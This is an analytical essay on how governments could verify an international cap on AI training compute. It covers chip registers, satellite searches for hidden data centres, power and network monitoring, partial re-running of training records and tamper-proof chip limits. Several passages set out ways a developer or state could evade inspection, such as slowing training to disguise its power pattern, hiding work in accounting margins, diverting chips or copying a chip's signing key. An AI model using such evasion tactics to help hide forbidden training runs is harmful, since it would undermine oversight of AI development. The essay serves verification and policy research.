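How closely governments have to look depends on how quickly a hidden site could break the limit. When training a model, an Nvidia H100, the usual unit of AI computing capacity, performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Sixteen of them perform 8 × 10¹⁵, so they would take 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft agreement's ceiling for a training run. A thousand would take 23 days. (The drafters' estimate of two years for 16 chips implies twice the speed, which H100s can reach with less precise arithmetic.)

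The table assumes that a site draws about one kilowatt for each chip.

| H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | 4 years | 400 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 8 months | 63 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 23 days | 6 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 2 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 6 hours | 23 days |

Suppose governments want at least a year to discover a hidden site before it can complete a forbidden run. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they must know about every site with more than 63 chips. With a limit of 10²⁶, they need to find only those with more than about 6,300.

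These times also shrink as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 16 chips four years to train today would take them 18 days four years from now. To keep the same warning time, governments that began by looking for sites with 10,000 chips would have to find sites with about 1,100 after two years and about 120 after four.

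### How many chips exist, and where

Nobody has published a complete register of the world's AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading chips to the companies that own them. It traced another 1.1 million to China but could not identify their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, 1% of them could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than two days.

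Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them, either. Epoch matched only 15% of the chips to particular data centres, although it looked only for large data centres.

New chips are much easier to track. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through packaging to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such tracking to be enough to control new supply today, because governments could halt production at any factory they could not monitor.

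For chips already in use, Scher and Thiergart propose a register of owners and locations, with inspectors who count the chips and check their serial numbers. They think both could be ready in less than a year if governments were strongly committed. Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips. Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips but someone has removed 500. If inspectors ask to see 60 chips, picked at random by serial number, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But if only 63 are missing, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, they would have to ask for about 460 to have the same chance. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits could keep chips from leaving. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years for jointly monitored exits.

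These checks reveal relatively little secret information. An inspector can count chips without seeing the software on them. A list of data centres would help a rival choose targets in a war, but as Baker and colleagues note, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Sales records are less reliable because a buyer can send the chips elsewhere. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. The case was still open in November 2026. Singapore and Malaysia are investigating whether servers sent through Malaysia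 went on to undeclared destinations.

A state can also rent chips in other countries. The American rules of 16 November 2026 require overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries to identify their users. An AI agreement would need similar records, since a count of the chips inside a state's territory would miss those it rents abroad.

A chip's replies to messages could also help verify its location. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the delay gives a maximum distance. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow the area, though not to a single building. Anyone who copied the key could use another chip to reply in its place, and a disconnected chip can't reply.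 Scher and Thiergart estimated two to four years for this method.

Congress may make location tracking compulsory for advanced American chips sold abroad. In 2026 a House committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would impose this requirement, and the Senate's annual defence bill includes a companion version, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. But the act would only inform the United States about chips it had exported. A reciprocal agreement would also have to give China similar information about chips in the United States.

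### Whether the large sites are all declared

Governments can look for undeclared data centres by searching for buildings with the cooling and power supply of one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can mostly find sites as small as about 10,000 H100 chips, or 10 megawatts. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. In one test, a program for identifying data centres recognised all those above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

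A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

Electricity records can help investigators find data centres, which draw almost the same power day and night, unlike most offices. But cold stores and some factories also use power this way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for investigators to examine individually, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Investigators would also need electricity companies to cooperate, which a government with something to hide could prevent.

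Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state trying to hide its data centres could conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single study of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic. They think a search for secret data centres might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but advise governments to rely mainly on tracking the chips. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images as a supplement to other methods.

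None of these estimates is good enough for the draft agreement. A hidden site with just under 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, so satellites might help verify a limit near that level, but not the draft's limit, which is about 160 times lower. Chip tracking would gradually make the search for hidden sites less important. If no new chips could reach a hidden site, its owner would have only those acquired before the agreement, and these would become obsolete.

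### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, a shutdown is the simplest measure to verify, because inspectors can confirm that a site has no power without learning anything about its software. But people use these chips to run existing models, so shutting them all down would be very expensive. Governments could instead let inspectors read the code, which also requires no new technology but exposes secrets that companies and armed forces most want to protect. Much of the research on verification aims to show inspectors less while still letting them recognise a violation.

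One such method limits the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must repeatedly exchange large updates, while a group that answers users' questions sends out little more than text. A limit of one megabyte a second on each group's connection to the outside would be ample for text. At that speed, an update to a model with 100 billion *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts), at two bytes each, would take more than two days to send, and ordinary training needs many thousands of updates. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart thought the method could be ready in less than a year.

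But the groups would have to be small. Scher and Thiergart give 128 chips as an example, but 128 H100s alone could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months. The method would therefore work better with a higher ceiling than the draft agreement sets. It would also interfere with permitted work on images and video, which needs faster connections, and it may stop working as researchers learn to train models with less communication.

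Sensors can measure how much power the chips draw. Training and answering questions usually produce different patterns of power use, but a developer could disguise training by running it perhaps 20% slower. Scher and Thiergart suggested that inspectors first read the code while recording the power pattern of permitted work. They would then need to see the code again only if the pattern changed. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this method could be ready within two years.

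Researchers have started to collect the data needed to verify what AI chips are doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, taken with sensors from Amodo Design. The recordings include training hidden in periods when the chip was supposedly answering requests, which is the kind of cheating inspectors would most need to recognise. The measurements were made in a laboratory where everyone cooperated, a much easier setting than a rival's data centre.

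Even with accurate sensors, small errors add up. A site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ useful operations a year. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would have to account for about 99.4% of that total. To rule out one of 10²⁶, they would have to account for only about 37%. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so in an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run declared as 10²⁵ operations might take 1.5 × 10²⁵. A developer could hide other work in the difference. Baker and colleagues think external devices are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share of computation.

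Recording the data that passes between chips might give more precise evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a cluster, even if the two sides have no processor they both trust. Inspectors could compare the fingerprints with the work the operator had declared. The method covers only known clusters. Recording all the traffic between chips would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues say manufacturers would first have to redesign the hardware that carries it. The operator would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key.

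Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about declared sites than the other researchers. They expect existing methods could prevent violations there, because inspectors could cut power to any chips they could not check. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to verify that working chips are not training a large model. These views are compatible, because governments could control declared sites fairly soon if they were willing to shut down whatever inspectors could not verify, but not if they wanted all the chips to keep working.

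### Which models they train and run

Some agreements would limit what a model can do or how developers train it, so inspectors would have to examine the model itself. The developer could keep a full record of each training run, including the code, the data and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would choose parts of the run at random, repeat them on other chips and compare the results with the record. If the developer had falsified 5% of a record with 10,000 parts, repeating 60 of them, or 0.6% of the computation, would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one false part.

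This *partial re-running* can confirm how a developer trained the model, but it cannot reveal a run that the developer left out of the records, so inspectors would still have to account for the rest of the chips' time. A developer might also invent a record that passes the check, a problem researchers have not fully solved.

The records contain everything a rival would need to copy the model, so a developer could not simply hand them over. Baker and colleagues propose a small computing cluster that both sides guard. The inspecting side would supply and operate the chips so it could trust the results. The inspected side would control what information left the building and might allow only a "pass" or "fail" result. Governments would have to build such clusters before inspectors could re-run sensitive work. Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of partial re-running as medium and estimated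 a lead time of one to five years.

A chip feature called *confidential computing* might protect the secrets with less guarding. It isolates a program and its data from the computer's owner, then signs the result to show which program produced it. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that current versions for AI chips do not support work spread across several chips, while leading training runs use hundreds or thousands. Baker and colleagues also expect skilled attackers could break existing versions.

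Checking which models people run is harder, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Inspectors could confirm that the public model was the one that had passed a safety test, but the developer could still run another copy on a few dozen chips elsewhere. Most of the methods Baker and colleagues examine would miss such small uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model inside a closely monitored data centre with very strong security. That could work for a new model, but not for one that anyone can already download.

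### What people can reveal

Large AI projects involve many people who could expose a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These figures probably leave out many of the workers who built and maintained the data centres. An employee might report a secret project or, when interviewed, contradict a colleague's account. Governments could encourage reports by paying rewards, allowing anonymity and giving inspectors regular in-person contact with staff.

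Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, and they can uncover hidden sites as well as forbidden work at declared ones. Their effectiveness is very uncertain. A government could choose a small, loyal team and keep it under surveillance, and a citizen who told foreign inspectors about a military project would take an enormous risk. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people may know what a project is doing. Interviews could also reveal unrelated secrets unless the two sides agreed on the questions beforehand.

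Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's cooperation. But they may be unable to share their evidence without revealing how they got it, so other members of an agreement would have to take their word for it.

### Chip limits that no state can change alone

Some researchers want the chips themselves to enforce a limit, using designs called *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEGs. In the version that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes, each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof box with a small second processor. This processor monitors the chip's instructions and data transfers and can keep the chip within an agreed limit.

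Under *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the rules on the device can change only if enough members of a group chosen in advance authorise it. The United States and China could therefore install a limit that did nothing at first. When their treaty entered into force, each government would sign the same digital instruction, and any chip that received both signatures would begin to refuse larger training runs. Neither government could impose the limit alone, and neither would have to go first. (A chip that never received the instruction would remain unrestricted, so inspectors would still have to check that each side had delivered it.)

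Deciding who may switch the limit off is harder. If that also required both signatures, a state whose rival was cheating with other chips could not release its own. If one signature were enough, either state could release its own chips at any time, and the device would add little to an ordinary promise. The limit could instead expire every few months unless both governments renewed it, so both would be released if a serious dispute prevented renewal. The designs permit different approval rules for different changes, so negotiators could choose any of these options.

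David Dalrymple, who developed the original idea, imagined chips that would apply agreed rules without reporting to anyone. No authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that important parts of this vision are probably infeasible in early versions, for both technical and political reasons.

Each government would also have to trust a device that its rival had helped design or held. Chinese officials would want proof that it contained no hidden way to spy on or disable their chips, and American officials would want proof that nobody had altered it in a factory or data centre. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that engineers cannot verify physical defences as rigorously as some other parts of the device, and that existing protection against tampering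 may not be good enough for international use. The devices would also have no effect on a large stockpile of chips that lacked them.

Experience with secure hardware justifies some caution. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to defeat a certified Intel security component. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacing a separate processor beside the chip would be cheaper. False alarms could be expensive too, since some designs would destroy the chip if they detected tampering.

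Scher and Thiergart estimated that FlexHEGs that can monitor or restrict a chip's work would take two to five years. A separate processor would be quicker to develop than a new AI chip, and technicians could add it to existing chips, but only to those they could find. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends working on simpler measures at the same time, including licences that must be renewed for a chip to keep working and chips that can communicate quickly only with a fixed set of others.

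### What could start on the first day

The table divides the methods by how soon inspectors could use them. The lead times are Scher and Thiergart's, from November 2024.

| Question | First day, if both sides grant access | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips, and where? | Counts at the largest known sites | Full register (less than a year); jointly monitored exits (up to two years); location checks by the chips (two to four years) |
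| Are all large sites declared? | Satellite images and national intelligence, mainly for the largest sites | Tracking of new chips from the factory; whistleblower programmes |
| What are the chips doing? | Confirmation that chips are off; inspectors reading code | Network limits (less than a year); power patterns (up to two years); FlexHEGs (two to five years) |
| Which models do they train or run? | Interviews; inspection of developers' own records | Partial re-running (one to five years); confidential tests on many chips |

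Starting quickly would require both governments to reveal more, because inspectors would have to see code and records that better equipment could later keep from them. If the governments accepted this, they could probably begin with a limit of around 10²⁶ FLOP, since a hidden site would need thousands of chips to reach it within a year. A starting limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would not be credible, because 1,000 hidden chips would reach it in 23 days. The governments could lower the limit as inspectors accounted for more of the chips, much as American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's missile numbers before the cuts.

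Much of the preparation does not require a treaty. The test ban's signatories built most of their monitoring stations even though the treaty was not in force, and governments could likewise test sensors and build a jointly guarded cluster now. Chinese and American researchers are already working together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate. The chip register is the most urgent task, because inspectors may later have to search for any chip sold before the register opens.
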